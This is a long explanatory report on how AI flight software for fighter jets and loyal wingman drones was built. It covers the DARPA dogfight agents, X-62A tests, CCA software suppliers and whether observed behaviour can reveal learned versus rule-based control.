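The organizers did not allow agents to learn during the events, so every agent flew with a frozen policy. Banger could adapt, and in the fifth fight he led the combat down toward the minimum altitude, hoping that Heron's agent would drop below it. The agent stayed above the limit because Heron had dealt with the problem months earlier, after its agents had broken the limit in almost half of their defensive situations. A viewer might have thought the agent was adjusting to Banger's new tactic.

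### Lockheed Martin's three policies and a selector

Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, has two layers, both learned. The lower layer holds three networks, each of which can fight a whole dogfight alone. The upper layer, the *policy selector*, is another network that picks one of the three ten times a second. The chosen network sends stick and throttle commands 50 times a second.

Pope and colleagues gave the three lower policies names that describe their habits:

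- Control Zone tries to get behind the opponent and stay where no maneuver can shake it off.
- Aggressive Shooter takes the shots that do the most damage, even if they leave it exposed.
- Conservative Shooter values shots at all distances about equally and tries to keep scoring, even if it scores little.

The engineers did not write maneuvers for any of these policies, but they wrote the rewards, and most of the difference in character comes from there. The reward for a shot includes a multiplier. For Conservative Shooter it is 3 at every distance. For Aggressive Shooter, between 1,000 and 2,900 feet, it is

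β(d) = 2 · ((2900 − d)/1900 + 1)

which rises from 2 at the far end to 4 at the near end. Both shooters also lack a reward that Control Zone has for being behind the opponent. In its place they have a penalty for pointing the nose away from the opponent, whatever the opponent's heading. As a result they learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. Nobody told them to attack head-on, but an engineer had removed the reason not to.

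People made many other choices about the training. They trained the two shooters only from positions in which one aircraft already had the other in its sights, while Control Zone also practiced from random positions. They supplied about 30 opponents in addition to self-play. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of the fights, and the team kept revising the rewards in response.

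The engineers trained the lower networks for up to a month, froze them, and then spent up to a week training the selector. The selector's reward was close to the contest's scoring, with smaller penalties for pointing away from the opponent and for flying low. Switching between policies helped. In sets of 100 test fights, the version that Lockheed entered won 62 and lost 26 against Conservative Shooter alone, and won 65 and lost 16 against Aggressive Shooter alone. The selector also used a different mix of policies against different opponents.

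In the final against Heron, Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, tended to break off its attack inside 800 feet and position itself for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking. PHANG-MAN scored 7 percent more shots, but from farther away, so each did less damage. Nobody had intended it to break off, and Pope and colleagues suspect that two of their own decisions caused the behavior. They had multiplied the aircraft's health by ten during training to give the agent more practice at shooting, and they had not given it any data on its opponent's remaining health. A single close pass would therefore rarely have finished a fight in training, and preparing for the next one was presumably the better strategy. A spectator could easily have mistaken the retreat for a hand-written safety rule.

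### Aurora's mixture

Aurora used both older and newer methods. Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues (2021), in *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)*, start their list with proportional navigation, a steering law that homing missiles have used for decades. In its usual form, it commands a sideways acceleration of

a = N · V · (dλ/dt)

where λ is the direction from the aircraft to the target, V is the speed at which they are closing and N is a constant that an engineer picks. If the target's direction stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course, and the law commands no turn. Nothing in it comes from training.

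The next design is an expert system, with state machines and objectives that pilots designed. Aurora also trained a neural network, first by imitation learning and then by reinforcement learning against the proportional-navigation and expert-system agents. A later version improved through self-play. The last design is a hierarchy, like Lockheed's, with a "master" above parts such as Snapper and Fine Acquisition.

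Hussain and colleagues describe the contest work as a combination of machine learning, rule-based methods and classical control, but they don't specify which version flew in the finals or whether every part of the hierarchy was a trained network. The hand-written rules may have run as code during the fights, or they may have influenced the agent only indirectly, through behavior a network learned by training against rule-based opponents. In the second case, the agent might fly rather like an expert system without containing any tactical rules.

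The team kept an explicit structure so that people could understand and trust the agent. One of its closing points was that "performance and trust/interpretability are hard to balance!" Aurora's heavy loss to Heron is consistent with that, though one match between two very different companies is weak evidence.

### Heron's head-on attacks

Most public information about Heron's agent, Falco, comes from its lead developer, Benjamin Bell, who spoke to Aviation Week. Heron trained Falco for about five weeks against a league of 102 other agents. These differed in their rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft, and Bell credited this variety for Falco's ability to beat opponents it had never faced. The training was "model-free", meaning that Falco learned only which commands tended to earn rewards and did not calculate where either aircraft would go next.

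Aviation Week mentions "billions of dogfights" in training, but it also gives figures of at least 4 billion "training examples" and the equivalent of 30 years of flying experience. A training example is more likely to be a single decision than a whole fight. A billion one-minute fights would take about 1,900 years, whereas 4 billion decisions at Falco's rate of ten a second would take nearly 13 years, which is the same order of magnitude as the reported 30.

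Falco won mostly by turning toward its opponent at the start and hitting it nose to nose. DARPA's commentators credited it with "superhuman aiming ability". It was natural to take this as a sign of learning, because pilots train under rules that forbid such shots, and a programmer who wrote tactics with pilots' help would probably have left them out. Trial and error in a simulator wasn't limited by those rules, and the contest's formula heavily rewarded close shots from any direction.

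Falco was a learned system, but its attacks alone did not prove it. A programmer who had studied the damage formula could have written a rule to point at the opponent and keep closing, and perfect data on the opponent would have made the aiming much easier. Some of the accuracy also came from people at Heron, who chose to have Falco issue commands only ten times a second, while many rivals seemed to use 50. Bell thought this smoother control kept opponents in the cone longer.

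### From the simulator to a real F-16

ACE moved the work to the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Test pilots had long used this aircraft, also called VISTA, to imitate the handling of other aircraft. Its upgraded software sends data about the aircraft's state to an outside program and turns that program's commands into control movements. A Lockheed engineer quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* said that agents send commands to the jet as if they were still flying its simulated model. Any program that produces suitable commands can fly the X-62A, so the aircraft itself doesn't show whether a network or a list of rules is controlling it.

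The first flights under agent control took place in December 2022. Space War names EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory as the four suppliers of ACE's algorithms. Shield AI had bought Heron in 2021, and the laboratory had built the contest's practice agents. Lockheed and Aurora, whose designs have the fullest public descriptions, are not on the list, so those descriptions are not of the agents that flew.

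These early opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot sat in the cockpit, ready to take control. The Air Force Research Laboratory's AACO program was also using the jet, for navigation tasks and simulated fights beyond visual range. In January 2023, Breaking Defense counted about eight flights for ACE and six for AACO, and reported that each program had developed its own AI. "The AI" that flew the X-62A was at least five different pieces of software.

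According to DefenseScoop (2024), ACE flew 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and its teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that period. Retraining a network changes its weights, which programmers don't usually count as lines of code, so the line count suggests a lot of ordinary programming around the networks. It does not show whether that code handled tactics, safety limits or just the connection to the aircraft.

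The teams reprogrammed the agents almost daily. An AACO official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that engineers could update agents with data from one flight and have them flying again within hours. This is quickly replacing one frozen policy with another, and neither account describes agents that learned in the air.

In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive positions, then moved to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from collision. The Washington Times (2024) noted that neither DARPA nor the Air Force laboratory said who had won.

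An official in DARPA's video said that the campaign produced no violations of the training rules that Falco had ignored. But the fights were still easier than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that VISTA did not integrate real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The agents presumably received the other jet's position from some cooperative source instead of having to find it.

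### Written limits around the agents

The X-62A has "safety trips", which monitor the aircraft and keep it within safe limits. The War Zone describes them as a major element of the agents. The Air Current, however, traces them to the late 1990s and reports that they cover more than 200 limits and stayed the same when engineers installed machine learning. The Air Current's account is more convincing, because AACO's official also treated the trips as a feature of the aircraft. If so, a network could fly the jet only within limits that people had written more than twenty years earlier.

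Researchers have since tried a subtler kind of limit, the *control barrier function*. It is easiest to explain with altitude. Let h be the aircraft's height above a minimum, and require that

dh/dt ≥ −k · h

If k is 0.1 per second (an invented value), an aircraft 1,000 feet above the minimum altitude may descend at up to 100 feet per second, and an aircraft 100 feet above it may descend at up to 10. The limit therefore tightens gradually as the aircraft approaches the minimum. The software passes on any command that meets the condition and replaces any other command with the nearest one that does.

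*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a week of tests of this method on the X-62A. It passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Because the pilot was human, the flights could not show how a trained network would behave when software keeps overruling it. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had tested the method with a trained network in simulation. The network, trained by reinforcement learning, held the aircraft's course, and a hand-designed layer turned it away from an approaching aircraft. The avoidance maneuver therefore came from the hand-written part of the system, even though a network was nominally flying.

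### Which of the agents were learned?

Officials described ACE's agents as machine learning agents. The commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, quoted by DefenseScoop, said the December 2022 flights were the first in which such agents steered a fighter. The description is credible because ACE grew out of a contest that learned agents had won, and because the same commandant complained that no one had a way to certify such agents for flight-critical systems. But it covers the agents as a group and does not establish that each one was learned from end to end.

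Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes extensive reinforcement learning but says the company used it "where appropriate", so some of its agent's decisions may have come from other methods. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* describes a clearer case of learned behavior, a *liquid time-constant network* that a team took from training to live flight within six months. The units in such a network respond faster or slower depending on their input, which does not require any change in the trained parameters. The word "liquid" therefore does not by itself mean that the network keeps learning in flight.

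| Software flown on the X-62A | How people made it |
|---|---|
| ACE dogfighting agents, as a group | Learned, at least in part |
| Shield AI's agent | Reinforcement learning for some functions, possibly a hybrid |
| Liquid time-constant network | Learned |
| AACO agents | Trained in simulation, with no clear public split between learned and written parts |
| Safety trips | Written |
| Control barrier limits | Written, and flown with a human pilot |

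Edwards Air Force Base also called the AI "non-deterministic", which readers could mistake for "learned". The word means that the same situation may not always produce the same action. It doesn't show whether a program was learned, because a frozen network can be fully repeatable and a rule-based program can include a random choice. Repeatability may also depend on hardware. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks with identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about one millionth on different graphics processors. At 50 commands a second, the differences built up and sometimes changed the winner. The team dealt with this by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the commands to two.

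### From 2024 to 2026

The dogfighting tests continued in 2024, and in May Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A's front seat. DARPA's next program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is aimed at multi-aircraft fights beyond visual range, where agents have to act on partial and uncertain information. This is a much harder problem than the one Falco solved, because the agents lack most of the information that the contest's simulator supplied.

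For flight tests, AIR will use ordinary F-16s converted by a program called VENOM. In July 2026, DARPA announced that an AI agent was controlling one of them in the air (DARPA, 2026). A pilot on board can use a switch to hand control to the agent or take it back. The conversion left the jet's core software unchanged, so in principle the Air Force could repeat it across its fleet. DARPA's announcement refers to "AI agents" and "AI models" but never mentions machine learning, reinforcement learning or any other way of making them.

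*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026, software from Lockheed's Skunk Works division used an infrared pod on the X-62A to intercept live aircraft 27 times in eight flights. The pod gives the X-62A a real sensor, which removes one of the main limits on the 2023 tests. The intercepts don't establish that the steering was learned, because proportional navigation, a classical guidance law, also steers toward a target that a sensor is tracking. The software could have used a trained policy, a classical guidance law or some combination.

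According to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), the Air Force has received more than 30 proposals for X-62A tests in fiscal years 2027 and 2028 and had planned to pick three. As more developers share the jet, it will be harder to infer one agent's design from another's.

### What outsiders could have known

Broadcasts, press releases and interviews revealed a good deal about the contest and the flights, but less about the software as time went on. The technical papers answer most of the remaining questions about Lockheed's contest agent and some about Aurora's. They help much less with the flights, because they mainly describe other agents or the safety limits.

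| Stage | Knowable without the papers | Not knowable without the papers or the code |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020, contest finals | Heron used reinforcement learning, and no agent could learn during the events | That Lockheed's agent switched among three networks, whether its retreat at close range was a rule, and what Aurora had combined |
| February 2023, first X-62A results | Four organizations' algorithms had flown a real F-16 against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot aboard | How each organization divided the work between trained networks and written code |
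| April 2024, dogfights made public | Officials called the agents machine learning, and written limits surrounded them | Whether a particular maneuver came from a network or from other code |
| July and August 2026, VENOM flight and infrared intercepts | An agent had flown a converted F-16, and another had intercepted aircraft using real sensor data | Whether training produced the behavior at all |

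## What is publicly known about the software that flies loyal wingman aircraft?

A loyal wingman is an uncrewed combat aircraft meant to fly with crewed fighters. The US Air Force calls its version the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), and in June 2026 it ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 (prototype YFQ-42A) and Anduril's FQ-44 (prototype YFQ-44A). The public knows which companies supply the software, how they divide the work and roughly what happened on several test flights. In their announcements of those flights, the companies don't explain how they produced the tactical behavior. The clearest claims of learned behavior come from experiments on other aircraft.

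### From the pilot's command to the control surfaces

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* distinguishes two kinds of software. *Flight autonomy* handles basic or preplanned operations, such as taking off, keeping to a flight path and landing. *Mission autonomy* lets the aircraft take complex action after a pilot in another aircraft gives it basic directions. Both sit above ordinary flight control, the fast loops that move the control surfaces.

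Suppose an F-22 pilot sends a wingman ahead on patrol. The details here are invented, but the order of the layers is the real one:

| Layer | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | Orders and a radar picture | "Patrol 20 miles ahead of me" |
| Mission autonomy | The pilot's directive and the positions of other aircraft | A patrol route, and a decision to turn toward a new contact or ignore it |
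| Flight autonomy | The route | A series of headings, speeds and altitudes |
| Flight control | The next heading, speed and altitude | Movements of the control surfaces and throttle |

Any of the software layers could be written by hand or learned. Engineers have written autopilots by hand for decades, so the two lower layers don't need training. Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent shows, however, that a neural network can also control the stick and throttle directly. A trained policy would be most useful in the mission layer, though written rules could do that job too.

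Descriptions of what mission software can do rarely settle the matter. Shield AI, for example, stated in a press release that its program, Hivemind, can reroute an aircraft around no-fly zones. This may sound like judgment, but a textbook search method called A* can do it. The program divides the map into cells, deletes the cells inside the no-fly zone, and keeps extending whichever partial route has the lowest value of

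f = g + h

where g is the distance flown so far and h is an estimate of the distance left. If a new no-fly zone appears, the program deletes more cells and searches again. Such a program computes its route by optimization and needs no training. Shield AI's description fits this method and a trained policy equally well.

### "Software sold separately"

The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the aircraft. The two connect through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard that every supplier has to follow. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, mission software companies build particular behaviors with a shared development kit, and the aircraft manufacturers then integrate the mission and flight software.

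A common standard defines the messages that pass between the mission software and the aircraft. If the software sends "heading 090, altitude 30,000 feet", the aircraft can carry out the command without any information about the program that produced it. A list of rules, a neural network and a person typing could all send the same message. The X-62A accepts outside programs in much the same way, but it is a single research aircraft, and the Air Force intends to field about 1,000 CCAs.

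This arrangement is officially meant to avoid dependence on one supplier. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* quotes Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the program, as saying that the best algorithms could go onto any compliant aircraft "regardless of the vendor providing the algorithm." The first pairings put Collins Aerospace's Sidekick on the YFQ-42A and Hivemind on the YFQ-44A.

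The Air Force has since widened the field, giving contracts to six software suppliers in June 2026: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also received money for the first of two six-month competitions, which should end with the choice of a primary supplier by summer 2027. The Air Force can still license software from any of the six throughout the six-year contract.

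The name "FQ-42" therefore identifies an airframe but gives little information about its behavior. Two airframes and six suppliers allow twelve possible pairings, before counting successive versions of each program. The choice of a primary supplier should make it easier to guess what a given aircraft is running, but an update could still replace a written tactic with a trained one without changing the outside of the aircraft.

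Even the date of a flight may not be enough to identify which software was flying the aircraft. In 2025 General Atomics flew its MQ-20 Avenger, an older jet drone that often stands in for a CCA, with both Hivemind and the company's own TacACE software aboard, and the aircraft switched between them in the air. Someone with video of a turn would need to know the minute it happened to tell which software controlled it.

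The Air Force will pay the full license fee only if the software provides a combat capability that matches what its crews need, judged partly by their feedback. A supplier should therefore earn as much for hand-written tactics as for a neural network if pilots are equally satisfied with them. The Air Force's announcement doesn't require suppliers to use machine learning.

### The YFQ-42A's first "semi-autonomous" flight

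On February 12, 2026, General Atomics announced that the YFQ-42A had flown its first semi-autonomous mission, with Sidekick as the mission software. The announcement, *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026), is typical of its kind and describes the flight in only a few lines. The crew turned on an autonomy mode from a ground console. A human operator on the ground then sent "various commands" to the aircraft, which carried them out "with high accuracy" for more than four hours.

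The company mentions "push-button autonomous takeoffs and landings" several paragraphs later, in a summary of the aircraft's first six months. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes them to the separate flight software, so they aren't evidence about Sidekick. The Air Force was already evaluating flight autonomy when the aircraft first flew in August 2025, according to its *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing*.

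General Atomics does not list the commands given during the four-hour flight. They could all have been like "fly to this point at 25,000 feet", which requires only waypoint following. A command like "keep hostile aircraft out of this area" would require the software to decide which aircraft to approach, from what direction and when to give up.

The phrase "high accuracy" is weak evidence that the aircraft was following specific instructions. If an operator orders a heading of 090 and the aircraft rolls out on 092, the error is two degrees, but there is no comparable number for a decision to break off an attack. However, press officers use such phrases loosely, and Ryan Bunge, an executive at Collins, did refer to combat. In the General Atomics release, he praises Sidekick's "ability to support a broad spectrum of combat-relevant behaviors". In the version that Air & Space Forces Magazine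 quotes, the software was integrated "to perform various combat-relevant tasks". Supporting a behavior is a weaker claim than performing a task, and neither version includes a specific example.

The magazine also reports that the software "interpreted" the operator's commands before directing the aircraft. General Atomics does not use that word in its account of the test. "Interpreted" suggests that the software had some freedom in deciding what to do, and it may have, but the company reported only that the aircraft executed its instructions.

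The flight was mainly a successful integration test. One company's software controlled another's aircraft for hours through a government standard, which is an achievement and probably what the Air Force most wanted to see. The release doesn't mention an opponent, a target or any choice between courses of action, and it doesn't specify whether Collins wrote Sidekick's behaviors or trained them.

The word "semi-autonomous" doesn't clarify this either. In the Pentagon's directive it describes who selects the targets, but General Atomics saved it for its first flight with Sidekick, which had no reported targets. The company seems to have meant that the aircraft flew itself under an operator's commands. Anduril used the word at an earlier stage of testing. Losey (2025), in *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*, reports that the company emphasized the semi-autonomous piloting of the YFQ-44A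 on its first flight test, in October 2025. According to Aviation Week's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Prototypes Progress On Autonomy Tests*, the aircraft didn't fly with Hivemind, Shield AI's mission software, until February 24, 2026, about four months later.

General Atomics calls the push-button takeoffs "autonomous" rather than "semi-autonomous", although a takeoff involves fewer decisions than almost any combat mission. A stronger label appeared in October 2026 in the headline of Stassis (2026), *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*. Ranking the three aircraft by these adjectives would tell a reader almost nothing about their software.

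### Missile shots and orders from a cockpit

In a later test, in July 2026, the YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a "digital target", one that existed only as data. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes an Anduril executive's unusually clear account of the sequence. The aircraft took off, Anduril's Lattice software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired.

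In the same article, Air Force Gen. Dale White says that such tests show the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This is compatible with the Anduril executive's version, though it may sound more independent. The operator chose the target and the software handled some of the steps between the order and the launch, which is semi-autonomous under the directive.

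Those steps might have included turning toward the target, checking that it was in range and releasing the missile. Engineers can code all of these by hand, and a trained policy could also perform them. Trevithick doesn't say whether the digital target maneuvered. A target on a steady course would have required few decisions. He credits Lattice and never mentions Hivemind, although Hivemind had flown on the same type of aircraft five months earlier, so it is unclear which company's software managed the whole attack.

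The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November 2026, also at a digital target (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). The Air Force said that earlier flights had checked whether the aircraft executed operator commands "precisely" (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). That is a sensible check before a live shot, but it doesn't test the aircraft's tactics.

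The best public hint of tactical behavior on a CCA came in early October 2026, when an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a YFQ-44A. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the drone's autonomy software carried them out with what the Air Force called dynamic maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. Such directives leave more for the software to work out than a heading does. Both CCA types had flown beside crewed fighters that summer, but the fighters weren't controlling them, so photographs of those formations aren't evidence of teamwork.

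### Where developers reported learning

The Air Force's earlier Skyborg program moved one set of software between airframes. Its Autonomy Core System flew on Kratos's UTAP-22 drone in April 2021 and on the MQ-20 two months later. The Air Force said the first flight showed basic skills, in which the software followed navigation commands, kept the aircraft within its performance limits and did not cross geofences, which are boundaries set for the aircraft. Ordinary written rules are enough to produce all of these skills.

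Kratos's XQ-58A Valkyrie is a stronger case for learned behavior. On July 25, 2023, the Air Force Research Laboratory flew one for three hours with software from the same team that supplied the AACO agents for the X-62A. The laboratory described the software as artificial intelligence and machine learning, and said the algorithms had matured over millions of hours of simulation. It also reported that an agent had solved a tactically relevant problem in flight, inside several layers of safety protection, but did not describe the problem in detail. Training probably produced at least part of the tactical behavior, which was separate from the safety layers.

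General Atomics was more specific about which of the MQ-20 Avenger's functions were learned. In December 2022, it flew the aircraft with software agents that it said were trained by reinforcement learning. One agent steered the real aircraft around simulated threats, others had it pursue a target together with simulated Avengers, and a hierarchical agent used sensor information to choose between courses of action.

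That description can't be assumed to apply to later MQ-20 flights. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 over Nevada, in a demonstration that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit* describes as self-funded. A company release quoted in TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* refers to "skills based unmanned autonomy". A skill could be any packaged behavior, such as flying an orbit or intercepting an aircraft, and a developer could make it by either method, so the term doesn't show that the MQ-20 used the same type of agents as in 2022.

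Europe's best-known example, an agent called Centaur, flew on a crewed fighter. Saab and the German company Helsing tested it on a Gripen E in May and June 2025, with a pilot aboard who could take back control. Centaur maneuvered the jet in fights beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. In the last of three flights, the opponent was a real Gripen D. Helsing describes Centaur as a product of reinforcement learning, so it is reasonable to conclude that its maneuvering was learned. The companies' announcement covers the flights but not the network or its rewards, and it leaves unclear whether the cue to fire came from training or a hand-written calculation.

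Saab also tried Centaur in the kind of combat that DARPA's AIR program targets, which Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes as the next step after mock dogfights. Saab could do this quickly because the Gripen E separates its tactical software from the software that keeps it safely in the air. A-GRA uses the same kind of layering, though the Gripen E's is inside a single manufacturer's aircraft.

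China has a comparable claim, supported by a published paper. In 2023 a team led by Huang Juntao, at an aerodynamics research center in Sichuan, described in the journal *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica* a dogfight between two small uncrewed aircraft. An AI agent trained by deep reinforcement learning flew one, and a person on the ground flew the other by remote control. The agent won in about 90 seconds. The paper supports the claim that a trained agent flew and won a real engagement, but it is weak evidence about Chinese fighters or wingmen, because the aircraft were small and the human lacked the view and physical sensations of a pilot in a cockpit.

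### Missile tests in Australia and Turkey

Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, developed with the Royal Australian Air Force, and Baykar's Kizilelma, from Turkey, went further than the American CCAs by each firing at a physical target in December 2025. Trevithick reports that an AIM-120 from the MQ-28 successfully engaged a jet-powered target drone, and that the Kizilelma fired two Turkish Gökdoğan missiles, one of them at a real drone.

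A hit on a real target is good evidence about the sensors, data links and missiles, but weaker evidence about the software that flew the launching aircraft. Both missiles have their own radar seekers and guide themselves in the last part of their flight, so the aircraft could have flown a straight line to a preset firing point and still produced a striking video.

The developers' general descriptions don't establish whether the software is scripted, rule-based or learned. Boeing says the MQ-28 uses artificial intelligence to fly independently or in support of crewed aircraft, which could describe anything from software that follows waypoints to software trained to choose tactics. Baykar advertised an autonomous close-formation flight by two Kizilelmas in late December 2025. Close formation takes precise flying, but an untrained controller can do it by measuring the gap to the other aircraft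 and correcting the error.

| Aircraft | Words used | Shown doing | Documented about how the behavior was made | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFQ-42A | Semi-autonomous | Following operator commands for four hours, firing a missile at a digital target | Collins supplied the mission software for the February flight | Whether Sidekick's tactics are written or learned |
| YFQ-44A | Semi-autonomous | Firing at a digital target, carrying out an F-22 pilot's directives | Shield AI and Anduril software have both flown on it | Which functions, if any, were learned |
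| XQ-58A | AI and machine learning | Solving a tactical problem in flight | Algorithms matured in simulation | The problem, and which parts were written |
| MQ-20 (2022) | AI pilots | Avoiding simulated threats, pursuing a target | Reinforcement learning for named functions | Rewards, network design and written limits |
| MQ-28 | Artificial intelligence | Firing a missile that engaged a target drone | Little beyond general statements | How the flight and tactical functions were made |
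| Kizilelma | Autonomous | Firing at a target drone, close formation | Little beyond general statements | How the flight and tactical functions were made |
| Gripen E with Centaur | AI agent | Maneuvering beyond visual range, cueing the pilot to fire | Reinforcement learning | How the cue was produced |
| Small Chinese drone | AI | Winning a dogfight against a remotely piloted drone | Reinforcement learning, in a published paper | Relevance to full-size combat aircraft |

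### Why developers mix methods

Shield AI, Aurora and the XQ-58A's developers used training where good behavior was hard to specify and kept hand-written code where they needed to predict or explain the result. Shield AI uses reinforcement learning "where appropriate", Aurora wanted people to be able to understand its dogfighting agent, and the XQ-58A's agent flew inside safety layers.

Firing a missile is the obvious place for a written rule. Suppose a trained policy maneuvers the aircraft, but the software releases a missile only if four conditions hold: the operator has approved this target, the track still matches it, it is in range, and it is inside the permitted zone. Each condition is either true or false, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and only one allows a launch. Testers can try all 16 in an afternoon. They could never try every situation that the maneuvering policy might meet,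 but they would know that no maneuver, however strange, could fire the missile without the operator's approval. (The sensors could still report a condition wrongly, and the rule would accept the error.)

This rule is invented, but it fits White's phrase about parameters that a pilot defines.

Training a network to follow waypoints would also take simulation, testing and probably months of argument with safety officials, all to replace an autopilot that already works. That effort can be worthwhile for tactics, where the number of situations grows quickly and hand-written rules start to conflict.

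### Why developers disclose so little

In July 2024, Air Force officials said five companies were working on mission software for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) but declined to name them, citing security, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Aviation Week reported in September 2025 that Collins and Shield AI had been selected, but the Air Force confirmed this only in February 2026. The companies building the aircraft, however, had been competing publicly since April 2024.

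Security is a good reason to withhold tactics. If an opponent learned that a wingman always abandons a chase at 40 miles from its leader, it could wait just outside that range. Training data and reward functions could reveal similar habits. Security is a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that a function was trained. Disclosing that fact might encourage an opponent to look for inputs that confuse a neural network, but most militaries would probably look anyway because they would assume the aircraft might use one.

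Commercial rivalry probably matters too, although the officials did not cite it. Six companies are competing for licenses, and each could learn from a detailed account of which functions a rival had managed to train. The companies also face little pressure to explain, since they can announce a first flight without the technical detail an engineer would want.

General Atomics named reinforcement learning when it described its own experiments in 2022, and Helsing did the same for Centaur. Those flights were demonstrations of a technique, whereas Sidekick and Hivemind are candidates for a combat fleet, and the Air Force has kept even the names of that fleet's suppliers secret for long periods. Sidekick and Hivemind could therefore use hand-written or learned tactics, even though the CCA announcements don't mention learning.

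## Can watching the behavior show whether it was learned?

The companies that build loyal wingmen publish videos of their aircraft but seldom explain how they made the tactics, so outsiders are left to infer the method from the flying. Watching can sometimes rule out a script, but it is much less useful for telling rule-based behavior from learned behavior, because both can produce the same reactions and most supposed signs of learning have other explanations.

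### Why a recording fits every explanation

Suppose an observer records a drone's situation s and its action a at n moments:

(s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), …, (sₙ, aₙ)

A script can reproduce this recording by issuing a₁ at the first moment, a₂ at the second and so on. A rule-based program can do it with n rules of the form "if the situation is sᵢ, do aᵢ". Training can fit a large enough neural network to the same n pairs. If the drone did two different things in the same situation, the rules and the network would also need a memory or a random choice, which either can have. All three programs reproduce the recording, but they could differ in anything it doesn't show. A person flying the drone by remote control could have produced the recording too.

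A longer recording is still finite, so it doesn't remove the problem, but it can make some explanations very unlikely. A script is written before the flight, so it can't respond to choices made during it. If an opposing pilot flips a coin before each of ten passes to decide whether to turn left or right, and the drone follows correctly every time, the chance that a script would have matched all ten turns is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The test doesn't separate written rules from a trained policy, since both can respond to the turn. It also fails if one company controls both aircraft, because the target's turns could have been planned in advance.

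A drone that doesn't react may still be running a learned policy. *ACE* (Autonomous Combat Environment, not DARPA's program), Greco's master's thesis from Milan, used reinforcement learning to train simulated F-16s to dogfight. In one version, each agent's gain was the other's loss, and neither landed a shot in ten test fights. Someone who saw only those fights might have thought both aircraft were flying preset routes.

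### Turning a trained network into rules

Researchers can convert some trained networks into if-then rules that perform equally well. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that turns a network into a decision tree. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on numbers, such as whether the ball is more than 10 units to the left, and each path through the tests ends in an action. A programmer can rewrite any such tree as ordinary if-else statements, as *DiPRL* (2026) points out.

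VIPER starts by letting the network play and recording what it does in each situation. A standard program fits a tree to those records, and then the tree plays. Its mistakes take it into situations that the network never reached, so VIPER looks up what the network would have done there, adds the answers to the data and fits a new tree. For the video game Pong, the researchers repeated this 80 times. VIPER also concentrates on the situations where a mistake is expensive, by giving each situation s a weight

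w(s) = V(s) − minimum over actions a of Q(s,a)

V(s) is the network's expected reward from state s onward, and Q(s,a) is its expected reward if it first takes action a. If even the worst action would not reduce the expected reward, the weight is zero and the tree doesn't need to copy the network in that state.

The resulting trees scored as well as the networks on two simple tasks and nearly as well on a harder one:

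| Task | Tree size | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 769 nodes | 21.0 (the maximum) | 21.0 |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 nodes | 200 (the maximum) | 200 |
| Making a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" run | 9,757 nodes | 4,189 | 4,014 |

Policies with the same score can act differently. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which one policy differs from the best policy in a single situation and loses the entire reward, while another differs almost everywhere and loses very little.

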